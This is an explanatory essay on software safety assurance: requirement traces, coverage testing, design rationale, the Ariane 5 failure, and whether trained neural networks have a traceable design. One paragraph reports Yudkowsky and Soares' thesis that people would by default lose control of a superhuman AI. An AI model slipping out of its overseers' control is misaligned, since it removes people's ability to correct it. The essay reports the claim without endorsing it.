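# Trained rather than designed: design rationale and safety traceability in neural networks

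## Requirements, traces and safety cases in conventional engineering

In engineering, safety assurance means showing, before a product goes into service, that it is unlikely to harm anyone. For the software in aircraft, cars and reactors, engineers usually write down what the program must do, design a program that does it, and record which part of the program meets which requirement. An assessor can use that record to trace a line of code back to a requirement, and then to the danger that prompted it. Neural networks, the kind of software behind image recognition and chatbots, fit this method badly because an optimisation procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine their outputs. People disagree about whether a neural network has a design in the sense that assurance needs and, if it doesn't, what could replace the missing links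 between the requirements and the program.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It consists of a claim, evidence such as test results and hazard logs, and an explanation of why the evidence is enough to support the claim. In a large case, engineers break the main claim into smaller and smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. The argument gives strong reasons but not proof, because nobody can test every path through a program of even moderate size.

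Safety cases came out of heavy industry. In 1972, as Rushby recounts in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), a British committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Two years later, an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 in 1988, the official inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Within a decade, reportable offshore accidents in the United Kingdom had fallen by more than 75%, although the effect of safety cases can't be separated from that of other changes the disaster brought about. The use of an explicit argument in safety cases came from the nuclear industry. In the late 1970s, British engineers considering an American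 reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system found that they had no good way to fit computers into the narrative reports they were used to writing.

The British Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted that definition in 2024 for its work on advanced AI models. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Holloway and Graydon (2018) object to the three adjectives because a bad safety case is still a safety case. A definition that covers only good safety cases leaves reviewers with no term for what they are judging.

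### From hazard to test

Aviation has one of the most closely specified chains from hazard to code. Its software standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and was developed jointly by RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The standard grades software from level A to level E by the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. Level A, the strictest, applies where the aircraft could be lost and has 71 objectives, while level E has none.

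First, a separate safety process outside the standard identifies and assesses hazards and produces requirements for the whole system. From these, the software team derives high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. The team then chooses a software architecture, which defines the components and how they connect, and writes low-level requirements for each component, detailed enough for a programmer to write source code without further information. A compiler turns the source code into the program that runs on the aircraft, and the team tests that program against the requirements. Level D requires only high-level requirements, while level C and stricter levels also require low-level ones. Car makers follow a similar process under the standard ISO 26262. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) describe how engineers derive safety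 goals from hazards and refine them step by step into software requirements, with four grades of rigour from A to D, where D is the strictest.

To illustrate the links, suppose a car must brake for an obstacle when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks. At a distance of 20 metres and a closing speed of 15 metres per second, it is 20 / 15 = 1.33 seconds, so the car brakes.

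| Artifact | Content | Traces to |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard H1 | The car strikes an obstacle in its path | |
| System requirement SR1 | The car shall brake by itself for an obstacle in its path | H1 |
| High-level requirement HLR1 | The software shall command braking when time to collision falls below 1.5 s | SR1 |
| Low-level requirement LLR1 | Call `apply_brakes` if distance divided by closing speed is less than 1.5 | HLR1 |
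| Low-level requirement LLR2 | Do not call `apply_brakes` if closing speed is zero or negative | none (derived) |
| Source code | `if closing_speed > 0 and distance / closing_speed < 1.5: apply_brakes()  # LLR1, LLR2` | LLR1, LLR2 |
| Test T1 | Input: 20 m, 15 m/s. Expected result: the car brakes | HLR1, LLR1 |

To get from HLR1 to LLR1, the team made an architectural decision that one component would measure distance and closing speed and another would decide whether to brake. LLR2 follows from the team's choice to calculate by dividing by the closing speed. When the gap stays constant, the closing speed is zero and the division has no result. When the obstacle pulls away, the result is negative and therefore less than 1.5. The people who wrote the system requirement had no reason to think of these cases. DO-178C calls such an addition a derived requirement and requires developers to give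 it to the people who run the separate safety process, so they can check whether it introduces a new danger.

The comment at the end of the code line is a requirement trace, a recorded link between a requirement and the design element, code or test that addresses it. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the typical trace as a comment in front of a function that gives the number of a requirement, which an engineer has looked up and typed in by hand. NASA guidance allows a table of requirements, design elements and code as an alternative.

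### Why traces run both ways

Engineers read such a record in two directions. They read forwards from the requirements to find any that no code implements. Suppose a second high-level requirement specifies a warning sound at 2.5 seconds, and no line of the program implements it. Somebody probably forgot to write the line. Engineers also read backwards from the code to find lines that trace to no requirement. Suppose the program also contains `if track_mode: release_brakes()`, left over from trials on a closed track. This may be an unintended function, meaning behaviour in the product that no requirement specifies, and here it could kill someone. According to NASA guidance, the aim is that the design covers every requirement and "that only what is required is designed".

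The same record helps engineers make changes. If the safety team raises the threshold from 1.5 to 2 seconds, engineers can follow the traces to the low-level requirement, the line of code and the tests they must revise.

Backward tracing depends on the honesty and attention of whoever types the comments. A hurried programmer could write "LLR1" beside the track-mode line, and the record would look complete. DO-178C therefore adds a check that does not rely on comments, called structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercised. The team first writes its tests from the requirements, then runs them while a tool records which parts of the program they reach. Since no requirement mentions a track mode, no test switches it on, and the tool reports that the line never ran. The team then has to find out why. A requirement or a test may be missing, or the code may not belong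 in the program.

The developer may not close the gap just by writing a test. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for the previous edition of the standard, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) warn against deriving tests from the code itself. Someone who writes a test this way tends to take whatever the code does as the expected result, and no amount of such testing can reveal a requirement that nobody implemented.

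The required coverage depends on the assurance level. Level C requires statement coverage, meaning the tests run every statement at least once. Test T1 alone achieves this for the braking line. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires each decision to come out both true and false. The team therefore needs a second test in which the car does not brake, such as one with an obstacle 30 metres away and a closing speed of 15 metres per second, which leaves 2 seconds to collision. Yet both tests would still pass if the programmer had left out `closing_speed > 0`. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which would reveal this omission because the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This requires a third test, with an obstacle 20 metres ahead that is pulling away at 5 metres per second. Without `closing_speed > 0`, the program would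 compute 20 / −5 = −4, which is less than 1.5, and brake even though the obstacle is moving away.

Testing every combination of conditions would be even more thorough, but the number of tests doubles with each added input. An expression with 36 inputs has 2³⁶ combinations, about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years to test at 100 tests a second. The modified criterion needs a minimum of 37 tests for the same expression. Expressions of that size are rare but do occur. In the level A software of five airborne units from 1995, Hayhurst and colleagues report two expressions with 36 or more conditions, compared with 16,491 with only one.

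Coverage of this kind raises confidence that the program contains no unintended function. The tests can still miss one in the lines they run if it appears only for untested values.

### What a trace leaves open

A trace records that someone gave a justification, but it doesn't show that the justification is sound. Aravantinos and Diehl regard traces as a pragmatic substitute for the argument one would really like to have, useful because they at least force people to think about a justification.

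The braking example has every trace in place, but its requirement is wrong. Suppose the obstacle is stationary and the car slows at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. At 15 metres per second, the software starts braking 22.5 metres from the obstacle, and the car needs about 14 metres to stop. At 30 metres per second, the software starts braking 45 metres away, but the car needs about 56 metres, so it hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second. This happens even though the code implements LLR1, LLR1 accurately refines HLR1, and the three tests pass with full coverage.

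DO-178C deliberately leaves this problem to a separate safety process. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the standard's implicit argument and found that its premises concern only correctness, although its conclusion concerns safety. The conclusion follows if the safety process has supplied requirements that cover everything needed for safety. If those requirements are bad, a team that follows the standard may well still implement them correctly. The accident record fits this division of labour. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software.

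The trace also does not contain the reasons for choosing 1.5 seconds over 2, or a fixed time over a threshold that rises with speed. Those reasons belong to the design rationale, which engineers may or may not write down. Standards can also lack stated reasons. Holloway and Graydon could find none for many of DO-178C's objectives, either in the standard or in its supporting documents. They recall that the committee behind it broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but agreed little on why. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by the same two researchers, grants that aviation software has a good safety record but argues that little is known about whether such standards work, or even what it would mean for them to work. The conventional method is therefore a less certain benchmark for neural networks than its paperwork suggests, though it does give an assessor definite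 places to look.

### How a neural network is made

The braking software received the distance to the obstacle as an input. A car that relies on a camera must first find the obstacle in the picture, and the chain of traces breaks at the low-level requirement for that step. Salay and Czarnecki ask how to specify recognising a pedestrian. Rules capture such a category only in part, and people also need examples to convey it. Developers therefore collect examples and train a neural network on them.

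Developers begin with an architecture, the fixed plan of the calculation. A typical network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The first layer's inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the last layer's output is the answer, such as the corners of a box around a pedestrian. The weights are random at first, so the initial answers are useless.

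The second ingredient is data, which consists of thousands or millions of pictures, each labelled with the correct answer. Developers usually divide them into three sets. They train the network on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set while they are still changing it, and keep the test set for a final assessment. The third ingredient is a loss function, a formula that measures how far an answer is from the correct one. It guides the training but is not part of the finished product.

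Training then reduces the loss by gradient descent. For example, a network might have a single weight, *w*, by which it multiplies its input, and a training example might pair the input 2 with the correct answer 6. If *w* starts at 1, the network answers 2, and the loss, here the square of the error, is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes, and here it is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. Because it is negative, increasing *w* slightly would reduce the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from *w*. With a learning rate of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the answer becomes 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the loss is zero. In a real network, the computer calculates the gradient for every weight at once, averages it over a small batch of examples,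 adjusts all the weights, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Developers seldom get a good network at the first attempt. They check the results on the validation set, change the architecture or the training configuration (such as the loss, learning rate, number of steps or random seed), and train again. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that this process produces memory values rather than code. The code of a finished network is comparatively short, and nearly all of it runs on every input, so structural coverage, which can expose a stray line in a braking program, reveals little. A network that recognises pedestrians differs from one that misses them in its weights, which no programmer wrote from a low-level requirement. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) therefore lists requirements tracing among the traditional techniques that may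 not suffice for such components. Proposals to trace requirements to the data and training decisions instead respond to the same difficulty.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained in two stages. A model takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Nobody needs to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the loss is 1.39 if that probability was 0.25 and 0.69 if it was 0.5. A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, but it is not yet a useful assistant.

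In post-training, developers train the pretrained model further on examples of good answers, often written by people for this purpose. They then commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers, from a second model trained to predict those comparisons, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Post-training usually adjusts the same weights that pretraining set, so a habit such as declining a dangerous request has no separate module that an assessor could inspect.

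## What a design rationale is and what it adds to a trace

The traces in the braking example don't record why the team chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An assessor who knew the reasons could judge whether they were good and whether they would still apply to a faster car or a wet road.

### Ways of recording reasons

*Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) defines design rationale as statements of reasoning that "explain, derive, and justify design decisions". It credits the design theorist Horst Rittel with first calling for designers to record their rationale systematically. Rittel thought that no objective test could settle disagreements about a design, so designers had to rely on judgement. In 1970, he and Werner Kunz introduced issue-based information systems (IBIS), a method in which users write down a question, the possible answers, the arguments for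 and against each answer, and the answer they accepted.

Between 1970 and 1980, several projects tried IBIS, including ones for the United Nations and the West German parliament, but none got past the pilot stage. One weakness of IBIS was that it couldn't record when the answer to one question depended on the answer to another. Raymond McCall, a co-author of the 1991 article, developed a variant that could, but using it still took a lot of work. In 1985, he asked two classes of about 20 students to use it while designing a shopping centre. They recorded their reasons until they began to draw the buildings, after which it was practically impossible to get them to continue recording. Fischer and colleagues conclude that a complete rationale is neither possible nor desirable, because designers make some decisions without conscious thought and would waste time explaining trivial ones.

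In 1991, MacLean, Young and colleagues proposed a more compact notation, QOC, in *Questions, Options, and Criteria*. It consists of questions about the design, options for answering them, criteria for choosing, and assessments of each option against each criterion. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, MacLean and colleagues regard a QOC diagram as a condensed version of the discussion that IBIS would record.

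The braking software has to determine when the car should start to brake. A car travelling at *v* metres per second and slowing at 8 metres per second squared needs *v*²/16 metres to stop. With a threshold of *T* seconds, it starts braking *vT* metres from a stationary obstacle. It therefore stops in time only if *v*²/16 ≤ *vT*, or *v* ≤ 16*T*.

| Option | Stops in time on a dry road | Avoids needless braking | Easy to test |
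|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 1.5 s | Up to 24 m/s | Fairly well | Yes |
| Fixed threshold of 2 s | Up to 32 m/s | Less well, as it brakes for more obstacles that the driver would have steered around | Yes |
| Threshold that rises with speed | At any speed | Well at low speeds | Less so |

A team designing a delivery van that can't exceed 20 metres per second might reasonably choose 1.5 seconds. That choice rests on assumptions about the van's top speed and the state of the road, which appear nowhere in the requirement, the code or the tests.

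*Intent specifications* (Leveson, 2000) proposed a type of specification meant to support how people solve problems. The later book chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* describes how it keeps the reasons alongside the requirements and the design, instead of in separate documents that engineers may never open. It has seven levels: management plans, system purpose, design principles, architecture, component design, physical form, and operation. The higher levels give the reasons for the lower ones, and links connect them in both directions. For the van, the top speed would appear under system purpose, the formula for stopping in time under design principles, and the threshold under architecture. An engineer who wanted to raise the top speed could follow the links and find that the threshold depends on it.

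### Faking a rational process

Parnas and Clements argued in *A Rational Design Process* (1986) that no software team has ever derived a system from its requirements in a fully rational way, and that probably none ever will. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Programmers discover facts that invalidate earlier decisions, but they try to save the work they have already done, so the design differs from the one they would have chosen if they had known those facts from the start. They also want to try out favourite ideas, and they reuse software from other projects to save money.

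Parnas and Clements nevertheless recommend that teams write the documents that an ideal process would have produced, which they call faking the process. When a change invalidates a design document, the team rewrites it as if the change had been part of the original design. They consider this legitimate because readers want to understand the program, not relive its discovery. Mathematicians do the same when they publish a short, clear proof instead of the convoluted one they found first. Parnas and Clements still want the team to record every alternative it considered and rejected, with the reasons, so that a maintainer can look them up years later. They report that the requirements document for the A-7E military aircraft was still helping testers choose their tests many years after the software went into service.

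The comparison with mathematics has a limit. A reader can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, and can check in the same way that 1.5 seconds is enough at speeds up to 24 metres per second. But the calculation doesn't show whether the van will drive only on dry roads. A tidied rationale must state such assumptions to be useful to an assessor, and leaving them out makes it misleading.

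### Four things an assessor may ask for

A request to "explain" a piece of software can mean at least four things, and an answer to one may not help with the others.

| What the assessor asks for | Example for the braking software |
|---|---|
| Design rationale: why the designers chose this option, and on what assumptions | 1.5 s is enough for a van limited to 20 m/s on dry roads, and 2 s would cause more needless braking |
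| Provenance record: how the software came about | A named programmer wrote the line in May and changed it in June, and the team used version 9 of the compiler |
| Mechanistic explanation: how its parts produce its behaviour | The program divides distance by closing speed and brakes if the result is below 1.5 |
| Evidence that requirements are met | Test T1 and the two further tests passed |

A trace helps the assessor find these things but can't replace any of them. Three other kinds of software show how they come apart.

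Undocumented legacy code is old software still in use, often after its programmers have left. Engineers can usually get a mechanistic explanation by reading the code. They may also have test results and a long service history, but if the requirements have been lost, they can't show that the program meets them. The provenance record may be only a few dates and initials, and the rationale is missing. *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* (Leveson and Weiss, 2004) describes how United Space Alliance, a spaceflight contractor, adapted aircraft GPS receivers for spacecraft. Its engineers received documents that contained equations but rarely explained how the equations were derived or why the constants were chosen. Those explanations had been in memos and letters that companies lost through retirements, office clear-outs and takeovers.

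Compiler output, the machine code that runs on the processor, is in a better position. The source code, compiler version and settings form its provenance record. The processor's manual defines what each instruction does, so a mechanistic explanation is possible, and tests of the compiled program provide evidence that it meets its requirements. But nobody on the team decided where in the processor to store the closing speed. The only rationale for that choice is the general rules that the compiler's developers wrote. This matters little as long as the compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, because the reasons for the source code then apply to the machine code too.

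Numerically optimised filter coefficients are closer to the weights of a neural network. A digital filter can smooth a signal, such as a series of distance measurements, by multiplying the latest readings by fixed coefficients and adding the results. An engineer specifies which frequencies the filter should let through and which it should suppress, and an optimisation procedure searches for the coefficients that come closest to meeting this specification. If an assessor asks why the seventh coefficient is 0.0831, the engineer can only answer that the procedure produced it. The engineer can give a rationale for the specification, the number of coefficients and the measure of error, and can easily keep a provenance record of all three.

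An assessor can calculate what a filter does from its coefficients, even if they were chosen by optimisation. If the coefficients are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, they add up to 1, so a constant signal passes through unchanged. A signal that alternates between 1 and −1 disappears, because 0.25 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0. Similar sums give the filter's response at every other frequency, and together these responses determine what it does to any signal. The assessor therefore loses little if nobody can justify the individual coefficients. The weights of a large neural network also come from optimisation, but no comparably short calculation shows what the network does with every input.

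### The Ariane 5 failure

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board chaired by Lions praised the completeness and traceability of the programme's documents, but the cause was a design error that years of reviews had missed.

The rocket tracked its own orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. Its software was almost the same as on Ariane 4, the previous model. One part of the software aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. It calculated a value related to horizontal velocity, called the horizontal bias, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5, the value was too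 large, so the conversion failed and the unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

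The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. They had found seven variables at risk but protected only four, because they had set a limit of 80% on the computer's workload. They left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, where the rocket's trajectory kept the value within the limit, but Lions reports that the engineers had not fully analysed what values it could take after lift-off. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the horizontal bias rose in proportion, a peak of 6,554 on Ariane 4, about a fifth of the limit, would have become 32,770 on Ariane 5, just over the limit, and caused the failure.

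The alignment software also didn't need to be running. On earlier Ariane rockets, keeping it running allowed a launch team to restart the countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. A team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5's launch preparation was different and didn't require the feature, but the developers kept it so that Ariane 5 would have the same software as the earlier rockets.

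The project's partners had agreed on a rationale for leaving the variables unprotected. But the board found no reference to it in the source code, and the volume of documentation had effectively hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. Suppose a programmer had written this beside the conversion: "Left unprotected to save processor time. The value stays below 32,767 on the Ariane 4 trajectory for the first 40 seconds of flight." To write that honestly, somebody would first have had to do the missing analysis. A reviewer for Ariane 5 could then have compared that limit with the new trajectory, which a note mentioning only a "large margin of safety" would not have allowed. A second note, explaining that the alignment software kept running only to allow a late restart, would have led the reviewer to ask why Ariane 5 needed it at all.

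Even a good note would have needed a reader who knew the new trajectory, but the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. Testing was another possible safeguard, and the board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. It recommended such tests, and also a search for every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive. It wanted engineers to give justification documents the same attention as code, and outside reviewers to judge the substance of the arguments instead of checking that a verification had taken place.

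### Reconstructing a lost design

When nobody recorded the reasons for a design, engineers can try to work them out from the finished product, which is called design recovery. Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross defined the term in a 1990 taxonomy, and the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering's *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology* reproduces their definitions. Reverse engineering means identifying a system's components and their relationships, and describing the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. Design recovery is a kind of reverse engineering in which engineers also use outside information, deduction and their knowledge of the field to find abstractions that they could not get from the system alone.

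An engineer who reads the braking code will find the threshold of 1.5 seconds and, with some knowledge of stopping distances, can deduce that it is safe up to 24 metres per second on a dry road. The engineer can't tell from the code whether the team chose the threshold for that reason or copied it from an older car. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, the designs engineers recover may not be the original ones, and there may never have been an explicit original. A recovered rationale, like the faked documents of Parnas and Clements, can still be useful if someone checks it against the product and the conditions of use. Researchers who study the internal workings of trained neural networks attempt a similar reconstruction.

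### What assurance loses without a rationale

Without a rationale, assumptions can stay hidden even when every test passes. If the delivery van can slow at only 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, a 1.5-second threshold is enough only up to 15 metres per second, but the van can reach 20. A reviewer who saw "dry road" in the rationale would probably ask about rain. Leveson and Weiss describe a real case involving SOHO, a solar observatory in space. Nobody had recorded critical assumptions about how its gyroscopes operated, and engineers violated them when they reused ground control software. The incident interrupted the mission.

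Changes are also harder to judge when the reasons for a design are missing. The team behind the Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA probe, reused software from an earlier spacecraft. According to the developers, one equation contained a factor of about 4.5 that converted imperial units to metric, but no clear comment explained it. The team replaced the equation because the new probe had thrusters of a different size, but inadvertently left out the conversion, and NASA lost the probe. A trace from the old equation to its requirement would have shown the team what the equation was for, but not why it contained that number. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* adds that, without the reasons, finding out whether a change affects safety is usually enormously expensive, if possible at all, and often means repeating earlier analyses.

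A system's good service record is also a poor guide to reusing it in a new setting if nobody knows which conditions the record depended on. Some design problems in the GPS receivers had not shown up in aircraft, which fly for minutes or hours, but could appear on much longer space flights. Leveson and Weiss also cite the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine in which a software error led to patients' deaths. The same error had been harmless in the earlier Therac-20.

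## The claim that neural networks are grown rather than designed

The engineers who adapted aircraft GPS receivers for spacecraft had lost explanations that somebody once wrote down, but many people who build or study neural networks believe that the weights never had such an explanation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei quoted Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI developer Anthropic, who likes to say that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

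Amodei compares training to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis, which roughly determines where it grows but not its exact shape. Developers likewise choose an architecture, a broad type of data and a training algorithm, and the model's inner mechanisms emerge from these. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, but when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produced one word instead of another.

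For safety assurance, the saying amounts to this argument:

1. The weights produce the behaviour that matters for safety.
2. An optimisation procedure set the weights, and nobody chose them for reasons.
3. Nobody can yet say, in terms of requirements, what most of the weights do.
4. Therefore no design rationale exists at the level where the behaviour arises, and a requirement trace stops at the edge of the network.

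### Who makes the claim

Aviation standards developers had reached much the same position four years before Amodei's essay. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE created a joint committee on AI, which SAE calls G-34 and EUROCAE calls WG-114. The committee's Statement of Concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), reviews whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with usual machine learning development methods. The committee concluded that the standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

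The committee's later slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrast conventional engineering with machine learning. In conventional engineering, humans design software for other humans to explain and audit, and the source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, humans can't directly understand the model's complex design, and the low-level design that the machine develops is "not directly traceable to functional needs".

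This wording grants that a trained model has a low-level design and attributes it to a machine. Olah's saying, as Amodei explains it, means that nobody directly designed the mechanisms. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, takes a position between the two in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which describes an AI system as something that "was not traditionally designed, but instead learned how to perform its task". According to the FAA, this troubles a regulator because conventional assurance assumes a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. The choice of word makes little practical difference to an assessor, because in all three versions there is nobody to ask about the weights.

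Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, draw a much stronger conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's main thesis is that if people build superhuman AI, they will lose control of it by default. The book has a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted". Its online *Resources for Chapter 2* says that AIs are code running on computers but violate many assumptions people usually make about human inventions.

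### Testing the premises

The weights produce the network's safety-relevant behaviour, but ordinary code produces some of the whole product's. Suppose a car's camera network draws a box around each obstacle, and ordinary code then calculates the distance and brakes. If the car hits a pedestrian because the network drew no box, an engineer will find no faulty line of code to correct. But if the network drew the box correctly and the code used the wrong threshold, the engineer can trace the fault in the usual way.

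The architecture also limits what any set of weights can do. Suppose each pixel in the camera image covers 0.1 degrees. An adult 1.7 metres tall is then about 10 pixels high at a distance of 100 metres. If the network shrinks the image sixteenfold before it does anything else, the adult is less than one pixel high, and no set of weights would let the network detect them reliably. Somebody chose that factor, perhaps to save computing time, and could have recorded the reason. The premise is closer to true for language models, because so much of their behaviour depends on the same weights, though developers can put filters around those models too.

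An optimisation procedure sets the weights, but it supplies little that could serve as a design rationale for them. In the earlier example of a network with one weight, the gradient and the learning rate explain why *w* rose from 1 to 1.8, so they belong in a provenance record. The closest thing to a rationale is that the step reduced the loss, but that is true of nearly every step in training. This explanation includes no rejected alternative and no assumption, such as a dry road, that an assessor could question.

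Much about an individual weight is also arbitrary. Each layer consists of units that each produce one number. If a developer swapped two units in the same middle layer of a typical network, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, the network's outputs would not change. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 equivalent orders, so an engineer would have no reason to choose one over another. The random starting weights help determine which order training arrives at.

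The absence of reasons for a network's weights matters mainly because people also can't tell what the weights do. An assessor can accept compiler output and optimised filter coefficients, although nobody chose their details, because the output can be checked against source code and the coefficients with a short calculation. Neither check works for a network's weights. Opponents of the argument reply that developers did choose the architecture, data and training objective for reasons, and that these choices are the design.

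### What people know about a trained network

The premise that nobody can say what most of the weights do is easy to overstate. Sean Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* begins with what people do know, including the objective of pretraining and the procedure that adjusts the weights to meet it. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can look up each number and follow the arithmetic that turns a given input into a prediction. If the developer has also published the training data, outsiders know what the model was trained on. For closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, Trott presumes that the developer's employees collectively know these things.

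He then identifies two gaps. The first concerns abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. A model that has learned to predict words makes predictions that depend on whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an event is plausible, or what a character in a story knows. Researchers disagree about whether such results show real abilities, and they have no thorough account of which abilities to expect from training or why they develop. The second gap concerns how the weights produce the behaviour. Researchers can describe roughly what each type of component does and calculate exactly what a given component does with a given input, but they can't tell which behaviours that component contributes to without further experiments.

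Trott illustrates both gaps with an imaginary machine made of cogs and levers. Its builders adjust it until it gives off the right pattern of exhaust fumes for each input. They then discover that it has also started to drive backwards and forwards in ways that suit the input, and they don't know which cogs make it drive. In safety assurance terms, driving is an unintended function. In a conventional program, engineers might find such a function by looking for parts that trace to no requirement. In this machine, the cogs that move the wheels may also produce the fumes, so every part could trace to a requirement.

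Some people think that researchers have already closed the gaps. An anonymous reviewer criticised one of Trott's manuscripts because, in the reviewer's view, people already know, more or less, how such models work. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz went further and told the UK Parliament that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Yudkowsky and Soares report in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on their book's website, that researchers who study the inside of models at the leading AI companies flatly rejected the firm's claim. On another page, *Why does gradient descent matter?*, they suggest that some of the disagreement comes from engineers who hear that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI, mistake this for a claim that nobody understands the training process, and object because they understand that process well.

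The premise could also become false. *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports that researchers have helped explain how language models represent concepts and carry out certain simple tasks. Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years such research would provide a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Even Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably" on their website to the question of whether intelligence is understandable in principle.

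A neural network is harder to explain in terms of requirements than in other terms. Suppose researchers found a group of units that become active when a pedestrian is in the picture. They would have learned something about the mechanism, but the software might be required to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, at night and in rain. To connect the mechanism to that requirement, they would have to show that the units respond in all those conditions and that the rest of the network uses their output correctly.

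The argument's conclusion combines two claims that rest on different premises. The first is that the weights have no design rationale, because nobody chose them. Later research can't supply one, though it could at best work out what a weight is good for, much as engineers reconstruct the rationale of an old program. The second is that engineers can trace a requirement to the network but not to particular weights inside it, because nobody knows what the weights do, and this could change with further research. If researchers showed which weights detect pedestrians, engineers could link a requirement about pedestrians to those weights, even though nobody chose them.

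### Where a trace should end

Suppose HLR2 requires the software to detect pedestrians. The code that runs the network is largely a line such as `x = relu(W[i] @ x)`, which computes one layer and runs again for the next. A programmer could truthfully label this line "HLR2", but could just as truthfully label it with any other requirement the network is supposed to meet, such as detecting cyclists. The line also carries out any behavior that no requirement covers, so an engineer who traces the code back to the requirements will never find an unintended function.

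In a short contribution to *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán raised this problem for cars. Under ISO 26262, a car maker must show that the finished product satisfies every safety requirement. If a requirement to stop for crossing pedestrians traces to a neural network, they asked, must the link point to specific parts of the network, or should it point to the training examples, such as a million pictures of crossing pedestrians?

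They proposed three possible end points for a trace, for further study: a "safety cage" around the network, a version of the network that humans can interpret, or the examples used to train and test it.

| End point | What an engineer could record | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cage | Requirements, code and tests for ordinary software that limits what the network can cause | Whether the network itself works, and whether the cage can detect its errors |
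| Interpretable version of the network | A link from a requirement to the part that meets it | Whether the interpretation is accurate |
| Training and test examples | A link from a requirement to the pictures collected for it | Whether the network learned from the pictures what the developers intended |

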